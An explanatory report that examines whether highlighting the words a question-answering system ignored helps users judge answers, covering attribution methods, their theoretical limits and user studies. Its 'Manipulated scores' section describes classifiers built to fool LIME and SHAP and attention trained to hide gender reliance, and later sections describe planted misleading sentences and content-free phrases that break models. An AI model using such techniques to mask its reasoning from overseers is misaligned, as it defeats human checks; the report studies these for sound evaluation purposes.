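# Showing users which words an AI system ignored: does it help them decide when to trust an answer?

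## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

A question-answering system answers questions posed in ordinary language, usually from a photograph, table or passage of text that comes with the question. One system received a photograph of a building and the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It correctly answered "very". It still answered "very" when researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how soon the bricks were fading or how fast the bricks were speaking.

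Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used the example to introduce a method for finding the words that a system ignores. The four researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google, applied the method to three systems, one each for photographs, tables and passages, and found that all three ignored important parts of questions. Most of the paper concerns the people who build such systems, but the end of its introduction suggests showing users which words the system ignored, because knowing this "can help the user decide whether to trust a system's response".

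The paper did not test that suggestion. Its experiments ran on models, no user saw a display, and its conclusion returns to helping developers. That is reasonable for a paper about analysing models, but it means the suggestion is still a guess about how people would respond. The idea still appears in recent work. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a setting in which a language model ends its output with a line listing the pieces of outside information it relied on, and the user sees only the answer and that line.

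### What the user would see

An attribution here is a score for each word of the input, measuring how much that word contributed to the system's output. An attribution visualisation displays these scores, usually by colouring or highlighting the words. In Mudrakarta and colleagues' display for the brick question, red meant a high score, blue a negative one (the word counted against the answer) and grey a score near zero. Very few words were strongly coloured. The system had relied on words like "how" and "bricks".

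The strength of each colour was scaled to the largest score in the same question, so every question had at least one word at full strength, even when no single word had much effect. Under the proposal, users should worry about the grey words, but highlighting normally draws the eye to the coloured ones.

An ignored word is a word in the user's input that had little or no effect on the answer. The evidence that "symmetrical" was ignored comes from a substitution test, which replaces the word with one of different meaning and checks whether the answer changes. A deletion test removes the word instead. A score, a substitution and a deletion can give different results, so the claim that a system ignored a word is incomplete unless it names the test.

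"Attribution" has a second meaning that is now at least as common. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) uses it for links between parts of an answer and their source documents. These links don't show which words in the question affected the answer.

The proposal also takes a tool used by developers and gives it to end-users, people who simply want an answer. A developer can look at attributions across thousands of questions, knows the right answer to each, and can retrain the system if a pattern looks bad. An end-user sees one display for one question, usually doesn't know the right answer, and has to decide now whether to trust the one given. A display that helps developers might therefore be useless to end-users.

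Mudrakarta and colleagues give a reason for optimism about lay readers. They argue that most people are experts at question answering and can pick out the important words in a question even if they know nothing about the system. That seems right for the brick question, where readers need no training to see that "symmetrical" matters.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Increased user trust is the obvious measure of whether displaying the ignored words helps, but a poor one.

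In this report, trust is a user's belief that the system's answer is right. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, define it similarly, as belief in the credibility and factual correctness of the information, and separate it from finding an answer useful. Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the user does with the answer: accept it, reject it or check it. The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses the reverse case, "reliance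 without trust", where someone depends on a system in which they have little or no confidence.

Philosophers disagree about how to use these words. Some hold, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) explains, that genuine trust is possible only between persons, so talk of trusting a machine is a category mistake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) allows for trust in AI and keeps "reliance" for things like stools, to which nobody attributes intentions. Neither view affects the distinction needed to judge a display, which is between what a user believes and what a user does. But *Formalizing Trust* adds the useful idea that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If users trust an answer more because coloured words look scientific, their trust is unwarranted, however good the system is.

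Lee and See's standard is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's reliability. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

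Calibration on average is not enough for judging a single answer. The photograph system in the 2018 paper was right about six times in ten. A user who knows this and trusts every answer moderately is well calibrated to the system as a whole, but cannot tell which answers are right. Lee and See describe two further properties of trust. Resolution is how finely trust separates better from worse performance, and temporal specificity is whether trust follows performance from moment to moment. Because the proposal is about deciding on a single response, it has to improve a user's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as opposed to accepting more or fewer of both. This report calls that ability discrimination.

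The table uses invented numbers to show why the difference matters. A system gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a user must accept or reject each one.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 45 | 15 | 22 | 18 | 63 |
| Display that only raises trust | 53 | 7 | 30 | 10 | 63 |
| Display that improves discrimination | 54 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 81 |

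With the display that only raises trust, the user accepts 83 answers, up from 67 with no display. They would probably report more confidence in the system, and a designer who looked only at ratings would count the display a success. But the user makes the same number of good decisions as before, because they accept eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, so this display increases overreliance. With the display that improves discrimination, the user still accepts 67 answers but makes 18 more good decisions than with no display.

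Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put the same distinction into numbers with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A separate quantity, the response bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the general tendency to accept, with negative values for a user who accepts readily. In the table, d′ is about 0.5 both with no display and with the display that only raises trust, while c moves from −0.4 to −0.9. The display that improves discrimination lifts d′ to about 1.7 and leaves c where it started.

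Real users discriminate rather weakly between correct and wrong advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When an AI system's advice contradicted a person's first opinion, people took the advice in 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% where it was wrong. Four of the datasets also had versions in which the system explained its advice, but the explanations produced no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias.

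An experiment has also found that a display can raise trust without improving decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people recommendations from a system about as accurate as they were, with or without explanations. On two tasks the explanations were highlighted words in a review, and on a third they were short written arguments about a law-school admission question. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. For beer reviews, people scored 89% with the recommendation and a confidence figure, and 88% when the most influential words were highlighted as well. On book reviews, however, highlighting helped somewhat when the system was wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect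 ones, but that explanations did not make them follow predictions more. A display can therefore raise acceptance, though it does not always do so, and a study that measures only acceptance or only trust will not show whether people are making better decisions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. It compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepted the same proportion of recommendations but picked the best ones to accept. Participants accepted too many recommendations, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones. A mark that made users warier of every recommendation would do little to help them choose which to accept.

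The proposal differs from these experiments in that its users may not have an opinion before they see the system's answer. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person and the system disagree, since someone who accepts an answer they already held may not have relied on the system at all. That makes sense for a dermatologist who has their own opinion. But someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer has no opinion that could conflict with the system's, and may have only the display to help them judge it.

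### Five conditions

For the proposal to work, five things have to be true together:

1. The tool identifies the ignored words correctly.
2. The user notices the mark.
3. The user can tell whether the ignored word mattered.
4. The mark is commoner on wrong answers than on right ones.
5. The user changes what they do accordingly.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched, but the proposal fails if any one of them is false. Experiments on models alone can test whether the tool correctly marks ignored words and whether the marks appear more often on wrong answers. Testing the other assumptions requires human participants.

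Telling whether an ignored word mattered is harder than the brick question suggests. Questions are full of words that a good system could safely skip. If a photograph shows only one building, "on either side of the building" may add nothing, so a display that greys it out is accurate but the omission is harmless. For each question, the user has to distinguish this kind of omission from the loss of a word like "symmetrical", often in a hurry.

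The requirement that marks be more common on wrong answers is easy to overlook, because it seems obvious that a system ignoring your words will get things wrong. Take the same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and suppose an important word is marked as ignored on 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. A marked answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, the same as an answer picked without looking at the marks. Suppose instead that the marks fall on 15 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A marked answer then has a 67% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one has an 18% chance. The marks could be perfectly accurate in both cases, but they help the user decide which answers to trust only in the second.

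Mudrakarta and colleagues did not report how often systems ignore important words when they answer correctly compared with when they answer incorrectly. Their closest finding was that misleading sentences planted in a passage fooled a system more often when those sentences kept the question words the system depended on. Their own showcase example also poses a problem for the proposal, because the system's answer, "very", was correct, and a user who saw "symmetrical" in grey might have rejected it.

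One fair reply is that doubting the answer was reasonable even though it was correct. The system also answered "very" when the question was about spherical or speaking bricks, so its answer was no evidence about symmetry, and the user would be right to look at the photograph. This reply works when checking is easy. But a user who can only accept or reject the answer still loses a correct one if they reject it because of a well-founded doubt.

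A user may notice a mark and understand it without changing their decision. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommends staff schedules. Participants looked at the explanations and said they valued them, but the rate at which they accepted the prototype's recommendations did not change significantly. The paper interprets this to mean that the explanations reassured participants, who did not weigh them as evidence.

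## What it means to ignore a word, and how well it can be measured

A display of ignored words can help only if the system really ignored the marked words. The three tests for this are a near-zero attribution score, deletion and substitution. They often agree, but a system can appear to ignore a word on one test and use it on another.

Most systems would give the same answer to "who is the current president of France?" if "current" were deleted, because people who ask about the president usually mean the present one. The system therefore ignored the word according to the deletion test. But a good system gives a different name when "current" is replaced with "first", so it used the word according to the substitution test.

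Deleting a word can also change an answer when replacing it does not. Suppose a system answers "very" whenever an adjective follows "how". If the question is "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", changing "symmetrical" to "spherical" makes no difference. Deleting "symmetrical" may well change the answer, because an adjective no longer follows "how". The system used the presence of an adjective but ignored its meaning. The user cares about the meaning, so substitution is the better test here.

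The result of a substitution test depends on which new word someone chooses. If a system answers "very" when asked how symmetrical a building is and again when asked how clean it is, it may have understood both questions, since a building can be both. The unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the system ignored the word. Mudrakarta and colleagues got more convincing evidence by using absurd substitutes, such as asking how fast the bricks are speaking, where "very" is not a sensible answer for any photograph. An automatic tool would have to find substitutes that good for every question a user types.

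Deletion and substitution also measure changes only in the answer the user sees, while an attribution score tracks a probability. The photograph system chooses from 3,000 possible answers by giving each a probability. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "very" from 90% to 60%, the word has a large effect on the probability, but the answer is probably still "very".

### How integrated gradients scores a word

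The scores in the 2018 paper come from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The score of word i is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the function the network computes, here the probability of the answer it gave. The question is x, and xᵢ is its i-th word. The baseline x′ is an uninformative input to compare the question with, and xᵢ′ is what it has in place of word i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the full question. In between, it is a blend of the two, which is possible because networks represent each word as a list of numbers. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the probability changes when word i changes slightly and the other words stay fixed.

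The method starts with every word at its baseline value and gradually moves them all to their actual values together. At each step, it measures how strongly a small further change in each word would raise or lower the probability. It then averages these measurements for each word and multiplies the average by the difference between the word's actual and baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

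Integrated gradients uses this fading because a gradient taken only at the full question can miss a word that mattered. Suppose an output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen from 0 to 1 entirely because of x, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the curve is flat there. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 because it includes the rise between 0 and 1.

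The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the question:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the system gave "very" a probability of 20% at the baseline and 90% for the full question, the word scores would total 0.7.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline, replacing the words with padding and leaving the photograph unchanged. Their scores therefore measure only what the words added to the system's guess from the photograph alone. Sometimes the words added very little, and the system gave the same top answer to the empty question as to the full one. The researchers excluded these cases because they considered the scores uninformative there.

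Leaving those cases out is sensible in a study of scores, but a product has to handle them. A warning seems most necessary there, because the user could have typed nothing and got the same answer. Such cases are probably common too, since the photograph system kept about 44% of its original accuracy when every question was blank. A display for users would need a separate message for them, based on a test that deletes the whole question.

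### Two worked examples

In both examples below, a variable equals 1 when its word is in the question and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is all zeros. Real networks are far more complicated, but simple functions can show what the scores cannot guarantee.

Start with two words that do the same job, as "both" and "two" nearly do in "are both of the two lamps on?" Let

F = x + y − xy

F is 1 if either word is present and 0 if neither is. The gradient with respect to x is 1 − y. As the words fade in together, x and y both equal α, so the gradient is 1 − α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. By symmetry, y also scores 1/2, so the two scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. But deleting either word alone from the full question leaves F at 1.

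Integrated gradients would colour both words, while a deletion test would mark both as ignored. Each result is correct by its own method's definition, but the deletion marks would mislead a user because the whole answer depended on the pair of words. Deleting words in pairs would reveal this, but it requires more tests. The brick question has 12 words, so there are 12 single deletions, 66 pairs, and 4,096 versions of the question if the tool tries every combination.

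The other example has words whose effects cancel. Let

F = (z + x + y − 2xy) / 2

Here x and y behave roughly like two negations, as in "is it untrue that the shop is not open?" The rest of the question is z. With z alone, F is 0.5. Adding one negation raises F to 1, and adding the second as well brings it back to 0.5.

The gradient with respect to x is (1 − 2y)/2, which becomes (1 − 2α)/2 along the path. This is positive for the first half of the fade and negative for the second, and the two halves cancel exactly. So x and y both score 0, and z scores the full 0.5. But deleting x moves F from 0.5 to 1. The system has handled both negations correctly, yet the display shows both in grey. A careful user who sees "not" in grey would have good reason to reject an answer that took the word into account.

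This contradicts a remark in the 2018 paper. In an informal summary of the method's properties, Mudrakarta and colleagues write that "influential variables always get some attribution". They call a variable uninfluential if changing it, with all else fixed, leaves the output probability unchanged. By that definition x is influential, but its attribution is zero.

Sensitivity(a), the axiom in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper, is much narrower than the remark. It requires a feature to get a nonzero score when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the predictions differ. It does not apply to a 12-word question compared with an empty one, because they differ in 12 places. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), applies to questions of any length and requires a variable to score zero if the function does not depend on it at all. A word that never makes any difference will therefore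 be grey. The display relies on the converse, that a grey word made no difference, which neither axiom guarantees.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own paper contains another counterexample, though they use it to make a different point. Let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, yet setting x₂ to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. They compare this with the Shapley value, a method from economics that adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. The Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. They call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective", but it determines whether an ignored-word display shows x₂ in grey.

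| Function and input | Variable | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Change in F if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y − xy, at x = y = 1 | x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (z + x + y − 2xy)/2, at x = y = z = 1 | x | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |
| smaller of x₁ and x₂, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Counterexamples show what can happen, but not how often. Mudrakarta and colleagues report that, in their photograph and table systems, changing low-scoring words did not change the response, while changing high-scoring words did. This is decent evidence that a low score was a useful guide for those two systems, but the mathematics does not guarantee it, so someone would have to check again for each new system.

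A uniqueness theorem also supports integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable variables with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for it as the natural choice in its family, but that each proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance. Even taken together, the axioms give no reason to think that a word with a score of zero could be deleted safely.

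### "Please" and "not"

Suppose someone types "please list the hotels that do not allow dogs", and the system lists hotels that do. It would have given the same list without "please" or without "not", so both words might well score near zero. Replacing "please" with "kindly" or "not" with "always" would not change the list either. None of these tests can distinguish ignoring "please", which was right, from ignoring "not", which was a serious mistake.

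Better scores would not fix this, because a score describes what the system did with a word, not whether the word mattered to the question's meaning. That judgment has to come from another source. A designer could keep a list of words that usually matter, such as negations and numbers, but the list would miss "please" in "what is the French for 'please'?" and would needlessly flag "not" in "tell me whether or not the pool is open". A second language model could judge which words matter, though it might misread the question in the same way as the first. Otherwise, users have to judge for themselves.

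### Whether the scores depend on the model

A score that describes a system should change when the system does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered in a picture, much as coloured words do in a text. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

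Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced essentially the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test. Integrated gradients had mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the recognisable outline of a bird, and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, still gave a similar order. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and when signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

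The formula helps to explain the bird because each score includes the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), which keeps the input visible in the scores regardless of what the network has learned. A pixel identical to the baseline scores zero in any network. Similarly, a word whose numbers are close to those of the padding would tend to get a small score for reasons that have little to do with what the system did. Adebayo and colleagues worked only with images, so the size of this effect for words is an open question.

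*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) softened some of the earlier verdicts. It found that the outcome of the weight-scrambling test depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on specially built tasks where one object in the picture determined the label. Neither result gives anyone a reason to trust a display because it highlights sensible-looking things, which matters here because the proposal's users can judge a display only by how it looks. The sanity checks are no reason to abandon integrated gradients, which does respond to the model, at least in its signed scores.

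### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed.

The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods, including integrated gradients. For text, they used a network that sorts news articles by topic and compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average sentence in their data. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared on both lists at the same rank. This measure is strict because two lists with the same words in a slightly different order can score zero. The share of words on both lists regardless of rank was higher, reaching 0.61 for plain gradients and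 gradients multiplied by the input. Correlations over all the words were about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME, a popular method, and the others, and about 0.2 to 0.4 for a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

An ignored-word display depends on which words rank lowest, but most of these measures cover only the highest-ranked words. The closest evidence comes from the correlations over all words, which suggest that two reputable methods would often grey out different words in the same question. Methods can disagree without any of them being broken. In the table of worked examples, all the columns are correct, and they differ because each measures something different. But a user sees the display from only one method and doesn't know that another method's display would have looked different.

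Experts also have trouble choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to people who work with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree about them. This would make displays more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about which words a person could delete, as when integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give zero in the example with two negations.

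Correlated words cause a further difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that when features are correlated, any ranking of them must give up at least one of faithfulness, stability and completeness. For example, if "both" and "two" do the same job, one training run might produce a network that relies on "both", and the next a network that relies on "two", with equal accuracy. A ranking faithful to each network would have to differ between them. Users would then see different words greyed out after an update, even though the answers were no better or worse.

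### What a score of zero cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general negative result about every method that is both complete, in the sense above, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model's features do not interact, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

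The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, for instance whether changing one feature a little would change the output, and who has only the scores to go on. Let sensitivity be the chance that this person detects a dependence that exists, and specificity the chance that they correctly find none where there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

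specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the scores and flipped a coin could do equally well.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness means that the score must equal F(x) − F(x′), whatever F does in between. If F rises and then falls steeply back to its starting value at x, the score is zero even though small changes at x change the output sharply. If F rises early and then levels off, the score is large even though small changes at x do nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They conclude that a zero score does not, in general, mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, and this matters for interpreting grey words.

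The theorem assumes continuous inputs, though the researchers say the proof carries over to discrete inputs with enough possible values. It also assumes a flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks. Its most important limit is that it covers the worst case, and a typical network might behave better. To check this, the researchers trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores revealed which features the output was sensitive to. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better on images. The researchers did not test text.

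Deleting a word also differs from the small changes in the theorem, because it moves the word all the way to its baseline value. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of deleting every word at once, but not that a single word's score equals the effect of deleting that word, as the worked examples showed.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Their guaranteed procedure can require many runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten continuous features takes about 20,000. But a short question with a short answer needs few. Deleting each word of the brick question in turn takes 12 extra runs, fewer than the 20 to 300 calls for integrated gradients. The result is also easier to defend, because these runs show directly whether the answer is the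 same without a word, whereas the claim that the system ignored the word is an inference from a score.

### Manipulated scores

So far the assumption has been that whoever builds the display wants it to be accurate. Two studies examined what happens when they don't.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) targeted methods that explain a prediction by feeding the model many altered copies of the input. These copies tend to look different from real data, so a model that can detect them can behave innocuously on them alone. The researchers built classifiers that did this while judging real criminal defendants purely by race. In one case, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and a meaningless feature received a score of the same size instead. LIME ranked such a feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but the simplest version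 of the attack still moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants.

The experiments used tabular data and did not cover gradient-based methods, which the researchers left for future work. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. The attack does not transfer directly to integrated gradients, which works differently. A display built on deletion is more exposed to the attack, because deleting words creates an altered copy of the input.

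Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did something similar with attention weights, which are numbers inside many language systems that people often read as showing which words the system focuses on. They trained a system to predict from short biographies whether a person was a physician or a surgeon, using data in which gender was a strong clue, and penalised it for putting attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". In one network, the share of attention on those words fell from 50% to less than 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Accuracy was 93.3% when the gender words were removed, so the penalised network was evidently still using them. It could carry their information into its representations of neighbouring words and put attention on those instead.

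Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the predictions with words highlighted according to attention. With the original weights, the students said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they said it had influenced none, yet they rated the highlighting only slightly less trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The sample was tiny, and the study used attention weights rather than integrated gradients scores, but it directly shows that people can wrongly assume, in every case, that a model didn't use a word because the word wasn't highlighted.

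Neither study shows that ordinary displays mislead in this way by accident, but they do rule out using a provider's own display as a check on a provider with something to hide. Such a provider could keep "not" from appearing in grey without making the system use the word.

### Long answers from language models

The systems of 2018 picked a single answer from a list or a table, or a span from a passage. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Integrated gradients therefore produces a separate set of scores for each token of the answer. At 20 to 300 calls per set, a 500-token answer would need 10,000 to 150,000 calls.

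*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by scoring only five positions in the answer and averaging the scores. It also tests masking each token of the prompt in turn and measuring how much the answer changes. When GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 classified the sentiment of film reviews, the best method tested was masking that compared the meaning of the original and new answers. Unlike integrated gradients, this method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on systems that companies offer only as a service. But it has to generate a new answer for every token it masks, which is much less practical for a prompt with several pages of text attached than for a 12-word question.

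Participants in a small user study found the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80% of cases. This is an encouraging sign that the explanations look plausible, but plausibility should not count for much given the experiments with random weights and manipulated attention.

Scoring the answer token by token also misses indirect effects. A word in the question may shape the first sentence of an answer, which shapes the conclusion. Scores for the conclusion will credit the first sentence and may leave the original word grey. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence back through the text the model has generated. On two sets of questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each, tracing beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. The comparisons measured how quickly the output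 degraded when the researchers removed the top-scoring parts of the input. Tracing therefore identifies influential words better than direct scoring, but the 11% improvement does not measure how many grey words the model really ignored.

Even those comparisons need caution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that methods differ in the scale of their scores and in how many words get a substantial one, and that these differences can affect the test results. Some of the newest methods have also had only small trials. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used seven prompts and eight models. The models it lists have between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so most or all of the eight are tiny by current standards. For one setting, the researchers ran each prompt 500 times to find the model's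 most frequent response. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a tool that deletes a word and gets a new answer must check whether the deletion caused the change.

A deletion test also needs a rule for what counts as a new answer. This is simple for a one-word answer such as "very", but two paragraphs can be worded differently and still state the same facts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) handles this by having another model judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Whichever attribution method was used, removing the parts of the input it ranked as most important often had less effect than one might expect, because a language model can write something plausible from memory. If a user pastes in a contract and asks about its notice period, the model might give the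 usual 30 days with or without the relevant clause. A deletion test would then correctly show that the clause made no difference, but not whether the model had used the clause or guessed.

A deletion may also change the answer only because the remaining text is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted deletion tests on images partly for this reason, since a network's output may drop simply because its training included no pictures with holes in them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of a faithful score. The score must predict the effect of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. People often type clipped or ungrammatical questions, so a question with one word missing is probably similar enough to a chatbot's usual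 input for the test to be fair. The test is probably unfair if most of the words are replaced by blanks, unless the developers trained the model on such inputs.

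## Tests that show models ignoring words

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested how much of a question their three systems needed by deleting, replacing and adding words and counting how many answers were still right. The systems are long obsolete, and the figures from 2018 do not describe current products. But the figures still show that an ignored word can be a poor sign that an answer is wrong.

### Photographs

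The photograph system answered 61.1% of questions correctly on a standard test set, compared with 66.7% for the best system at the time. The researchers ranked words by how often each had the highest attribution score in a question. The first six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They then deleted every word not on the list from the questions, starting with an empty list and gradually lengthening it.

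With an empty list, every question was blank, and the system got about 27% of questions right from the photograph alone, which was 44.3% of its original accuracy. With only "color" on the list, it kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of that still came from the photographs, since any question without "color" in it remained blank. The researchers suspected that the system used generic words to choose a type of answer, then picked a likely answer of that type for the picture.

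They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. For example, if it had correctly answered "What colour is the bus?", it would usually have given the same answer to "What colour is the tweet?"

That figure may overstate how often the system ignored the subject. The researchers used ten nouns that consistently had low scores, so replacing the subject with one of them was close to deleting it. A noun that the system responded to more strongly might have changed more answers.

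Words that should have made no difference could also change the photograph system's answer. The researchers built phrases with no content from generic words that had high attribution scores, and put one in front of each question. Accuracy fell to 35.5% with "in not a lot of words", 32.5% with "in not many words" and 31.7% with "what is the answer to". It was 19% when a question counted as right only if the system answered it correctly with each of the three phrases. By the same count, accuracy was 46.9% with three control phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". The control phrases also lowered accuracy, but the attribution scores helped the researchers find phrases that lowered it much more.

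### Tables and passages

The table system turned each question into a short program of four operations on the table, such as selecting the first row and printing a name. It was right 33.5% of the time. Content-free phrases before or after the question reduced this to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for control phrases. The comparison is a little unfair because the attack had four phrases with which to break each answer and the control had only two. But each attacking phrase on its own also lowered accuracy more than either control did, to between 10.0% and 23.5%, compared with between 29.5% and 32.3% for the controls.

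Some of the system's choices depended on words that people often leave out. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation, and removing it made the answer wrong. Deleting all such small words reduced accuracy to 28.5%. Someone who typed "top ethnicity", as people do in a search box, could have got a worse answer than someone who typed the full question.

The system could also be right for a reason that had little to do with the question. Asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it picked the first row of the table, which was correct only because the table listed nations in order of gold medals. "Gold" had an attribution score of 0.98 in favour of picking the first row, while "most" scored −0.62, counting against that choice even though it made the question about ranking. On tables with altered contents and row order, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. A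 display of ignored words would not have revealed this problem, because neither word was grey.

To test question answering on passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues reused an attack by Jia and Liang, which adds a misleading sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer. When the question was whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low score, and a planted sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. When the question was where Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had a high score, and a planted sentence about New Zealand had no effect.

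The researchers checked this pattern on 1,000 altered cases, all of which the system had answered correctly before the alteration. The planted sentence failed to fool the system in 63% of cases where it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 40% of the remaining cases. This is the best support in the paper for showing scores to users, since the scores partly predicted when the system would go wrong. But these passages, unlike most, contained sentences planted to mislead the system.

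### When keywords are enough

Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018), in *How much should you ask?*, ran a deletion test on a different system for answering questions about passages. They used LIME to rank the words in each question by importance, then removed them one at a time, starting with the least important, for as long as the answer stayed correct. The system answered "sedimentary" to the question "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?", and it gave the same answer when only the word "type" was left.

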